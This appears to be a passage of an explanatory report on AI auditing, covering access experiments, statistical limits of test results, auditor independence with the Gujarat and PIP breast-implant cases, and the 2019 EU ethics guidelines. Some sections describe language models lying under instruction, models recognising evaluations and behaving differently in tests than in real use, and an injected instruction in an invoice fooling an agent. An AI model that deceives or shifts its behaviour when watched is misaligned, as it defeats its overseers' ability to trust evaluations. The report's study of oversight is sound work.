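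### An experiment on what access is worth

The debate has mostly been about access to the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, asked whether more queries or more computing power could make up for limited access. Cen also co-wrote the 2024 case for black-box access as a minimum. The 2026 paper mentions an investigation at OpenAI in which outside researchers could not query the main model involved.

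The researchers simulated an auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to do one audit task. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it had, and how many parameters it contained, which stood for the auditor's computing power. They trained the probe 64 times at each combination, with different random choices each time. They drew contour lines through combinations that performed equally well. These lines show how much of one resource can replace another.

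A neural network passes its input through successive layers of calculation. The researchers began with access to the model's answer alone. They then added the raw score behind the answer, followed by the hidden layers, in order from the output back towards the input.

In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, defined here as the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a program selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the gap is 0.10. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, making some fairer than others, and allowed the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. They measured its mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated and true gaps.

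For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A fairness gap is a difference between average outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs, and one with thousands of queries could simply subtract one group's average from the other's. The benefit of larger probes is partly due to the set-up, because the probe's input grew with the number of queries and the smallest probes had layers only one neuron wide.

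The second task involved a dishonest developer. In a hiring audit, for example, the auditor submits one applicant's details and the developer returns the model's response to a different applicant. The researchers chose a substitute as similar as possible to the original, but with the opposite result and about the same confidence. They scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.50 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

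The probe scored about 0.50 when given only the yes-or-no answers of 1,500 small classifiers, regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a "yes" looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to. On average, adding the classifiers' raw scores improved the result by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06 and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it retains traces of the substitute's details, which do not fit the applicant the auditor submitted. Together, these gains brought the score to only about 0.7, averaged over all probe sizes and numbers of queries. The experiment also assumes that a developer who swaps the answer will hand over the genuine activations that go with the substitute. A determined cheat might fake those too, though this would be harder.

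The third task was to detect lies by four language models with public weights: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from an existing dataset in which models judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. The average AUROC scores were:

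| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Auditing with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer gave slightly better results than auditing with 3,000 transcripts and no internals. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score on average, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, where deeper layers also continued to help. If regulators set a legal minimum for access based on one model, it could therefore be wrong for another.

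The researchers then tested the probes on unfamiliar kinds of lie, in which a model denied knowing an answer after the user stated a harmful purpose, chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, or contradicted its established description of itself during a game. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the changed answers, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. For probes with access to hidden layers, more training transcripts usually made performance on unfamiliar lies slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which may be absent when a model lies for other reasons. An auditor who relied on the 0.99 would badly overestimate how many lies the probe could catch.

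These results give auditors and companies some room to bargain. A company that will not open its model to a fairness auditor could allow more queries instead. More queries would not help an auditor looking for substituted answers, because the outputs contain no sign of the substitution. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. They did not vary access to training data, documents or logs, so the experiment does not show how much that access helps.

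It is unclear how far the numbers apply to commercial systems. The classifiers in the first two tasks took five input values and had three hidden layers of at most 32 neurons, and their artificial data had none of the errors and omissions of real job applications. The four language models are closer to real products, but their lies came from a benchmark that labelled every reply as honest or false, and working auditors seldom have such labels. The contour lines also use the best of 64 runs as judged on the test data, which overstates the probes' performance, although a better design might get more from the same resources. Researchers would need full access to a closed model to draw these curves for it, and its developer is reluctant to give that access.

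## What a passed audit does not show

Even if the auditor has full access and the system passes every test, the audit shows only how one version of the system did on those tests. People who rely on the result usually want to know something broader, such as whether a medical chatbot will ever recommend a lethal dose or whether a bank's software treats its applicants fairly.

### Failures too rare to find

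Surgeons faced the statistical part of this problem before AI auditors did. In the 1990s, some surgeons reported series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of a rule published in 1983 that if none of n patients suffers a complication, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n. None of the published series Eypasch examined included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the risk of such an injury could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 operations or as high as 12 in 100.

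The rule takes only a few steps to derive. Let p be the chance that a system fails any one test. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who has seen no failures can work out how large p would have to be for such a clean record to have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n. "95% confidence" here means that if the failure rate were any higher, the tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The approximation is good even for small samples. For 20 tests it gives 15%, and the exact figure is 14%.

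If an AI system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1% at 95% confidence. At that rate, ten million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show this. To lower the bound to one failure in a million uses, the auditor would need three million tests without a failure.

A good system can also fail such a test by bad luck. If the true failure rate is 0.05%, half of what the auditor would accept, 3,000 tests will produce at least one failure about 78% of the time. The auditor then has to estimate the rate from a larger sample. Estimating a rate of 0.05% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 7,700 randomly chosen cases, according to the formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026).

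Enlarging the test set adds little evidence about the rarest harms. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a clean result, meaning a test with no failures, should shift belief between two possible failure rates, one twice the other. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result on all 520 is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate, which is very weak evidence. If the higher rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean results would be less than twice as likely under the lower rate. Kaur compared eight sets of safety tests with this standard and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

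A test by skilled attackers can provide much more evidence than an ordinary prompt. Kaur imagines a team that would break an unsafe model nine times in ten and a safe one only one time in ten. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the model is safe are nine times what the auditor previously thought. Getting as much evidence from ordinary prompts, at the 0.1% rate, would take about 4,400. But if the team breaks safe models just as often as unsafe ones, its failure is no evidence either way. Someone therefore has to measure both rates, but companies that advertise an attack's success rate usually give only one.

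### When the tests differ from real use

The 3/n bound assumes that the tests are independent random draws from real use and that the auditor recognises every failure. If an auditor makes 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 requests a hundred times each, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a request, the true sample size is closer to 30 and the bound is about 10%. The average can also hide failures in a group that the auditor hardly tested. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists apply the rule to subgroups of patients, such as age groups. Similarly, if only 60 of the 3,000 tests were in Polish, the bound for Polish speakers is 5%.

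*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm before accepting a report that there was none. AI auditors often use another model to grade thousands of answers. If that grader misses half of the failures, 3,000 tests with no detected failures support an upper bound on the failure rate no lower than 0.2%.

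Malicious users look for requests that get past the safeguards. Once they find one, they can repeat it and share it with others, however rare it was in the test set. For ordinary use, auditors can make their tests more realistic by drawing them from records of real conversations, if privacy law allows it, but an unreleased product has no such records.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can also try again after failing. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with four stages. An auditor starts the agent ten times at the beginning of each stage, and it fails all forty times. If every failure in real use would send the agent back to the beginning of the task, these results support the claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual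 stages. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than in the prepared tests, and the audit does not check this.

### Findings that go out of date

A company can change a system the day after the audit. It may retrain the model, connect it to a search engine, or reword the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. The users can also change, as when pupils start asking a homework helper about medication, which the auditor never tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

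Outside testers may not see a new version of a model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The institute's findings on earlier Anthropic models do not necessarily apply to this one.

Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. For the homework helper, an auditor might write that the finding covers version 2.3 with its content filter on, used by pupils writing in English, and expires after twelve months or when the company next retrains the model. An expiry date alone is much weaker, because if a company updates its model every month, an annual audit covers the current version for only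 about one month in twelve.

Canada, for example, already requires federal institutions to update impact assessments of their automated decision systems both on a schedule and when the systems change, as Cen and Alur note in their survey of audit laws. Deciding which changes matter is harder. A finding about a frequently updated product will lapse almost immediately if every change counts. But if only substantial changes count, someone, often a company employee, has to judge whether a change is substantial before testing it.

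Continuous monitoring can catch changes that nobody thought were important. Brundage and colleagues suggest automated checks for things that change quickly, such as a model's behaviour and settings, and periodic in-depth reviews for slower-moving matters such as governance. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger further reviews. If an auditor runs 300 fresh tests every night and an update raises the failure rate from almost zero to 1%, that night's tests have a 95% chance of revealing the change. If the rate rises only to 0.1%, the chance is 26%, and reaching 95% takes about ten nights. By then, some failures will probably have reached users. Monitoring also will not reveal a kind of harm that nobody has written a test for.

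### The model, the product and the organisation

An audit can also be correct about one part of a system but miss a problem in the whole. Suppose a hiring program shortlists 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so its impact ratio is 1 and it passes its audit. Managers then interview 36 of the shortlisted men and 24 of the shortlisted women. Women's chance of an interview is two-thirds of men's, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for mistakes like judging a whole system or organisation by one part of it.

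Testing a model alone can make the finished product look more dangerous than it is. A model may answer dangerous questions in a laboratory test, while the product's filters block nearly all of them. Human supervision is also hard to judge from the model alone. Requiring a doctor to confirm every diagnosis the software suggests offers little protection if the doctor has twenty seconds per patient.

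Some risks arise outside the product. Thieves may copy a well-behaved model and remove its safeguards, or a company may use a more capable model internally without releasing it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware, security and how it makes decisions about safety.

A wider audit needs more access and more kinds of expertise, so several firms may have to work together. Its conclusions can also be less exact. An auditor can count how often a model gives a harmful answer, but has no comparable measure of whether managers would delay a profitable release on a safety team's advice. Minutes of past decisions help if the company has faced such a choice before.

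### Behaviour under test

A company may mislead an auditor by substituting answers, submitting an unrepresentative system or tidying up its procedures for the visit. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Only the highest would let auditors rule out deception serious enough to affect their conclusions, and the researchers do not consider it feasible yet.

Models may also behave differently during tests, even if the company is honest. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. This makes good behaviour in the test harder to interpret, though it does not show that the model behaved better as a result.

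*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compares how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six behaved worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose.

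An auditor therefore cannot correct for test recognition by lowering every model's score. Running more tests may not help either. Kaur points out that if a model follows a single policy whenever it infers that it is being tested, an auditor may learn little more than that policy from thousands of results, and the 3/n bound no longer applies. The best available check is to compare test results with behaviour in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. But an outside auditor needs the company's cooperation to do this, because the records of real use belong to the company.

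### Choosing between definitions of fairness

Testing cannot settle what "fair" should mean. Suppose a bank uses software to refuse loans to people who are likely to default. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, but more people in group A would default. In both groups, the software refuses 80% of those who would default and 20% of those who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
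| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Correctly refused | 40 | 16 |
| Mistakenly refused | 10 | 16 |
| Share of refusals that are mistaken | 20% | 50% |

One reasonable definition of fairness is that the software should make errors at the same rate in both groups. This software meets that definition, because someone who would repay has a 20% chance of being refused in either group. Another reasonable definition is that a refusal should be equally reliable in both groups. By that definition the software is unfair to group B, where half of the refusals are mistaken.

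Suppose the bank gets better information about group B and avoids 12 of the 16 mistaken refusals there. The software now meets the second definition, because 4 of group B's 20 refusals are mistaken, which is 20%, as in group A. But it no longer meets the first, because people who would repay have a 5% chance of refusal in group B and a 20% chance in group A.

The conflict does not depend on the particular numbers. If the error rates are equal, the group with fewer defaulters has fewer people to refuse correctly and more to refuse by mistake, so mistakes make up a larger share of its refusals. Software that catches any defaulters can satisfy both definitions only if the groups default at the same rate or the software never refuses anyone who would repay. The impact ratio is a third measure and differs from both. Before the improvement, the bank approved 50% of group A and 68% of group B, a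 ratio of 0.74. Afterwards it approved 80% of group B, and the ratio fell to 0.63, although nobody in group A was worse off.

The COMPAS software scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had labelled Black people high-risk more often than white people. The company behind it replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups.

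An auditor can report all of these figures if the bank knows which group each applicant belongs to, though many companies lack this information. But a legislature, a regulator or the company itself has to decide who should bear the consequences of the mistakes, which statistics cannot determine, and write that decision into the audit criteria. The auditor may also need to scrutinize the default rates, since a bank only learns whether people repay if it has lent them money.

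An audit also needs a rule for inconclusive evidence. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical hypothesis test, whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption. Suppose a bias audit covers so few applicants that the gap between men and women could be due to chance. The company passes if the audit presumes that it complies, but not if it has to prove that it does. The amount of evidence required also determines how often the audit will condemn a fair system or clear an unfair one, and without more data, reducing one kind of error increases the other.

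### What audits establish well

An audit is most conclusive when it finds a fault, because one harmful answer that the auditor can reproduce shows the fault exists, no matter how many other tests the system passes.

A clean result is good evidence against common failures. An auditor needs only 299 random tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. In Kaur's comparison of failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean run through AdvBench's 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. Even a single failure would favour the lower rate, because a rate of 1% would produce about five on average.

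Auditors can also settle many questions of fact without generalising from a sample, as they did at pymetrics by reading the code. Comparisons between versions can be convincing too. If the old version of a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 60 of 1,000 test conversations and the new version in 20 of the same 1,000, the update has almost certainly helped with conversations of that kind, even if real patients also ask about other things.

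## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

A good test is of little use if the auditor does not report the result honestly. A company that commissions its own audit also decides whether to hire the same auditor again. Suppose a firm earns $200,000 a year from auditing a hiring program and finds that the program marks women down. If the firm reports this plainly, it may lose next year's fee, and other vendors may avoid it for being strict. If it softens the wording, outsiders probably won't notice.

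An auditor paid by the client can favour it without being corrupt, because an audit involves many borderline judgements and all of them can be decided in the client's favour. Credit ratings have a similar problem, because companies often pay for their own. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

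### Payment, choice, evidence and publication

An auditor can lose independence in several ways, and fixing one of them does not fix the others.

A regulator may appoint the auditor but leave the company to pay. The company can dispute the fee or pay late if it dislikes the draft. Payment in advance, which Northeastern University said it had received for the pymetrics audit, removes that threat. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required upfront payment for the same reason. But advance payment secures only the current fee, and the auditor may still be hoping for another contract.

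Even if an industry fund paid every auditor the same fee, a lenient auditor would attract the most customers as long as companies chose their own auditors.

Even when a regulator chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may have to work from logs that the company can edit. Germer (2026) makes this criticism of the FRONTIER Act in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, arguing that oversight begins too late without records made at the time of the events.

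Even if an auditor does the work properly, the company that receives the report may never release it. A company that controls publication can also commission several audits and publish only the most favorable one.

### Grading an auditor's independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* grades audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on each of three scales. Auditors of these agents often use AI too, so one scale measures how much technology the auditor and the agent share.

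| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technology shared with the audited system | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditee reviews itself | Same model, tools and safeguards | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Another version of the model, with some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the system cannot edit but its provider can |
| 2 | A separate firm hired and paid by the auditee | A different vendor's model and tools; at most a shared cloud service | Signed records with an outside witness, so later changes show |
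| 3 | An auditor appointed and paid by a third party, with enforceable access | No shared AI component | Records made in secure hardware, so invented entries show too |

Shared technology matters because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. If a hidden instruction in an invoice fools the agent processing the invoice, it will probably also fool an auditing agent built on the same model. Adding more AI auditors has limited benefit. In a study the paper cites, nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent opinions. A person who repeats a check by hand shares none of this technology. If a company will not disclose which model it uses, the auditor gets at most a 1 on this scale.

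An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its grades for control, evidence and technology, because one weak point is enough to get an undeserved pass. An audit by a regulator's appointee gets 0 overall if the auditor uses the auditee's own model and relies on the agent's account of itself. Most commissioned audits can get no more than 2 because the auditee pays, and they get 1 if they rely on ordinary company logs. The paper provisionally suggests at least 2 on every scale for high-risk systems. For safety-critical systems, it suggests 3 for control and evidence and 2 for technology.

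The scheme is a useful checklist, but the single grade is rather crude. The paper acknowledges that splitting one level of one scale in two could change an audit's grade even if the audit stayed the same. The scheme also has no separate scale for control over publication. The paper also calculates how many faults different kinds of audit would expose, assuming that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it catches, a firm paid by the auditee 90%, and an auditor appointed by a regulator 100%. Evidence from India suggests that the 90% figure may be far too high.

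### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires a private firm, which visits in three seasons, measures the pollutants in its air and waste water, and reports to the state's Pollution Control Board. The system had safeguards that people now propose for AI audits. The board had to recertify each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

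The safeguards did not work. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The board considered the reports unreliable and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board was not following them up, but the court refused.

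Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random to continue under the old system. For the other half, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, then about $900, which covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
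- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. At those plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, many of them just below it. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, the auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for particulates (soot and dust) when 59% were. The auditors therefore reported at most about one in eight of the plants over the limit.

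Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings usually vary), with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to lose from an honest report because the board reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

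In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms. This is strong evidence that the old arrangement had caused much of the false reporting.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If no one repeated the readings, an auditor could take a bribe on top of the higher fee. Without random assignment, an auditor who wanted more work would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. And random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of taking measurements.

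Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. The financial incentive seems much the same in AI auditing, but the remedy depended on conditions that AI auditors often lack. A second team could return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. Someone could likewise recheck an impact ratio using the original data. An auditor's opinion that a company's risk management is "appropriate" is harder to check, because a second auditor may disagree in good faith.

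Random assignment also works best when there are many similar clients and many qualified auditors, but there are only a few frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models. Gujarat also had a regulator that punished polluters. Without the threat of penalties, more honest reports might not have made the factories any cleaner. The regulator was willing to take part, too. It approved the changes and had members on the study team, according to the charity 3ie in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

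### The breast implants that passed inspection

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold almost a million defective breast implants between 2001 and 2010. Under EU law, PIP needed approval from a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has authorised to check whether products meet legal requirements. PIP itself hired and paid its notified body, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland.

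PIP hired TÜV to assess its quality system for design, manufacture and final checks, and to examine the implants' design file. The file specified a silicone gel from the supplier Nusil, but from October 2002 PIP filled many implants with a cheaper gel of its own. TÜV inspected the company 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*. The French health products agency discovered the fraud in March 2010. There were an estimated 400,000 victims, most of them in Latin America.

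PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel when they knew the auditors were coming, and deleted records of its purchase from the company's database. But they did not alter the records of Nusil purchases, which showed that PIP had bought no Nusil gel in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 implants. TÜV's auditors examined the purchasing department that November, and could have discovered the fraud by comparing the amount of gel bought with the number of implants made.

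Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany, sued TÜV for €40,000, and the German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what duties a notified body had. The court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the devices or read the manufacturer's business records, but had to take all necessary steps if there was evidence that a device might break the rules. The court added that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming compensation from them to national law.

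French courts took years to settle whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed the decision. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that reversal in 2018, according to a summary by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The Paris appeal court also found TÜV liable that May and set provisional payments of €3,000 to €6,000.

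TÜV argued that matching purchases to production was complex, and that it had to do this only if it already had reason for suspicion. It also said that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other manufacturers' until late 2009. The Cour de cassation rejected the first argument in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). TÜV's own staff had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit. The mismatch was in records they had examined, so it was itself reason for suspicion and justified an unannounced visit.

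A second judgment on the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), concerns independence more directly. Auditors from TÜV's French sister company, its subcontractor, had recorded serious and repeated departures by PIP from the approved quality system, including in sterilisation and complaint handling. But they played these down, grew steadily closer to PIP, and recommended that it keep its certificate. The court held the subcontractor liable as well.

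The 2023 judgments confirmed that TÜV was at fault but sent questions of compensation to another appeal court, in Lyon. The Aix court had contradicted itself by making TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001, before the fraud began. PIP's founder had received a four-year prison sentence for fraud and the company had gone into liquidation, leaving TÜV as the main target for claims. TÜV's lawyer complained that the courts were pursuing the company that validated PIP's procedures when PIP had committed the deception. The Cour de cassation ruled against TÜV again in January 2024, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026).

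The possibility of such claims gives auditors a reason to be strict, but a weak one if compensation comes more than ten years later. Assigning PIP an auditor at random might not have exposed the fraud either, because any auditor who announced the visit would have seen the same staged factory. Comparing two sets of records would have exposed it. An auditor of hiring software could also compare the number of applicants in the company's test file with the number it billed customers for, which might reveal that someone had left out inconvenient applicants.

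### Changing the auditor's incentives

The mildest remedy is accreditation, in which an outside body checks that auditors are competent and impartial, and can withdraw its approval. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 already sets impartiality requirements for firms that certify AI management systems. But Gujarat's auditors were certified and TÜV was a notified body, so approving auditors achieves little unless someone also checks their work.

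An oversight board can check auditors. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of listed companies under a nonprofit board, which decides who may carry out audits, investigates auditors and fines them. The listed companies still hire and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but that proposal failed.

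Deb Raji, a researcher on algorithmic accountability, has proposed a similar board for AI. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), the board would certify auditors, set standards and oversee audits. A national incident reporting system would help decide what to audit first, and a regulator would obtain data from companies for certified auditors. Raji suggested the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, because it already has legal powers to demand information. The auditors Raji envisions have no contract with the company they audit and often represent the people its system affects. The company could not choose its auditor, but someone else would have to pay.

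Under a pooled-fee system, every company covered by the rules would pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue, and a regulator would assign auditors and pay them from it. The Gujarat experiment tested a similar arrangement, but with money raised for the study rather than fees from companies.

Cooling-off periods deal with personal ties. An auditor might have to wait two years before taking a job with a company it has audited, and a firm that designed a company's controls might have to wait the same time before auditing them. Rules that make companies change auditors can limit the kind of closeness the French court described, but an auditor who has to leave one client still needs to attract others. False reporting was widespread in Gujarat despite the three-year limit there.

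Some audit executives now want rules for their own trade. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six large technology companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under a White House accord. Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on the quality of audits. Federal News Network's commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

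Both firms have a commercial interest. Schellman provides accredited AI audits, as Desai's article discloses, and strict entry requirements tend to favour firms that already meet them. The point about undercutting is still sound, since Gujarat's auditors were selling reports for less than the measurements cost. But Desai's proposed rules would still let companies choose and pay their auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

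### Cost, expertise and capture

Independent audits can cost more. The fixed fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what factories had been paying, though much of the reporting they had paid for was false. A small AI company may have more reason to complain, because a fee like the one pymetrics paid could be a large share of a start-up's budget. Desai warns that expensive requirements would shut smaller developers out. Regulators could require less of low-risk products, and a fund that companies paid into according to their revenue would move much of the cost to larger companies. Those companies would probably object to paying for audits of their competitors.

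A shortage of qualified people is harder to overcome. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, observes that the Illinois AI safety law requires an audit by a profession that does not yet exist. Desai points out that testing a model and examining a company's controls require different skills, and that people with one set of skills are not automatically qualified to assess everything. A regulator could form teams by drawing auditors at random from each specialism. However, many people who understand the most capable models have worked for the companies that build them, so a long cooling-off period would exclude some of the best candidates. Auditors could use AI to make up for the shortage, but they would then have to avoid relying on the same technology as the auditee.

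The overseer may also come to serve the industry it supervises. Central assignment could make this worse, because a company would need to influence only one office to get a lenient auditor. Gujarat's experiment partly guarded against this by barring the colleges that repeated the readings from auditing those plants themselves, so they had no customers to lose by contradicting an auditor. An AI regulator could likewise separate auditing from checking and publish how often the checkers disagreed with the auditors. It could also publish how it assigns auditors, so outsiders could see whether some companies kept getting lenient ones.

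## The European expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines

Even an honest, properly paid auditor needs criteria to judge by. In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 52 members' tasks included proposing standards for AI systems and their makers. The group published its "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI" on 8 April 2019. Because the group was independent, the guidelines are not official EU policy, and they are not binding.

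The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society in *AI at the service of society* (2019), a set of slides for a European Parliament event. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta grouped the lobbying associations with the companies and counted 26 members, exactly half the group. They counted only four experts in ethics.

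The group released a draft on 18 December 2018 and invited comments until 1 February 2019. It received more than 500, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Metzinger's slides show that the group planned to deliver the final text on 20 March, less than seven weeks after the consultation closed.

### Four principles and seven requirements

The group called AI trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. "Robust" means that the system works reliably and does not cause harm by accident. The group assumed that organisations would obey existing law and gave guidance mainly on ethics and robustness. In *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, an assessment for the German think tank cep, Gasparotti and Hoffmann (2019) object that the guidelines therefore do not help developers comply with the laws that apply to them.

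The ethical part starts from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group derived them from the fundamental rights in the EU's treaties and charter. Respect for human autonomy means that people keep control over their own decisions and that AI does not unjustifiably deceive or manipulate them. Fairness covers discrimination, the distribution of benefits and burdens, and people's ability to challenge a decision. Explicability means being open about what a system is for and explaining its decisions as far as possible. The principles can conflict. For example, face recognition may help the police prevent harm but reduce the privacy and freedom of everyone who walks past the camera.

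From these principles the group developed seven requirements:

- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed decisions and can supervise or override the system.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is accurate, reliable and secure, and there is a fallback plan if it fails.
- **Privacy and data governance:** the organisation protects personal data, checks the quality of its data and controls who can use them.
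- **Transparency:** the organisation can trace and explain the system's decisions, and tells people that they are dealing with AI and what its limits are.
- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** the system avoids unfair bias, disabled people can use it, and those it affects have a say in its design.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** the organisation considers the effects on society, democracy, the environment and future generations.
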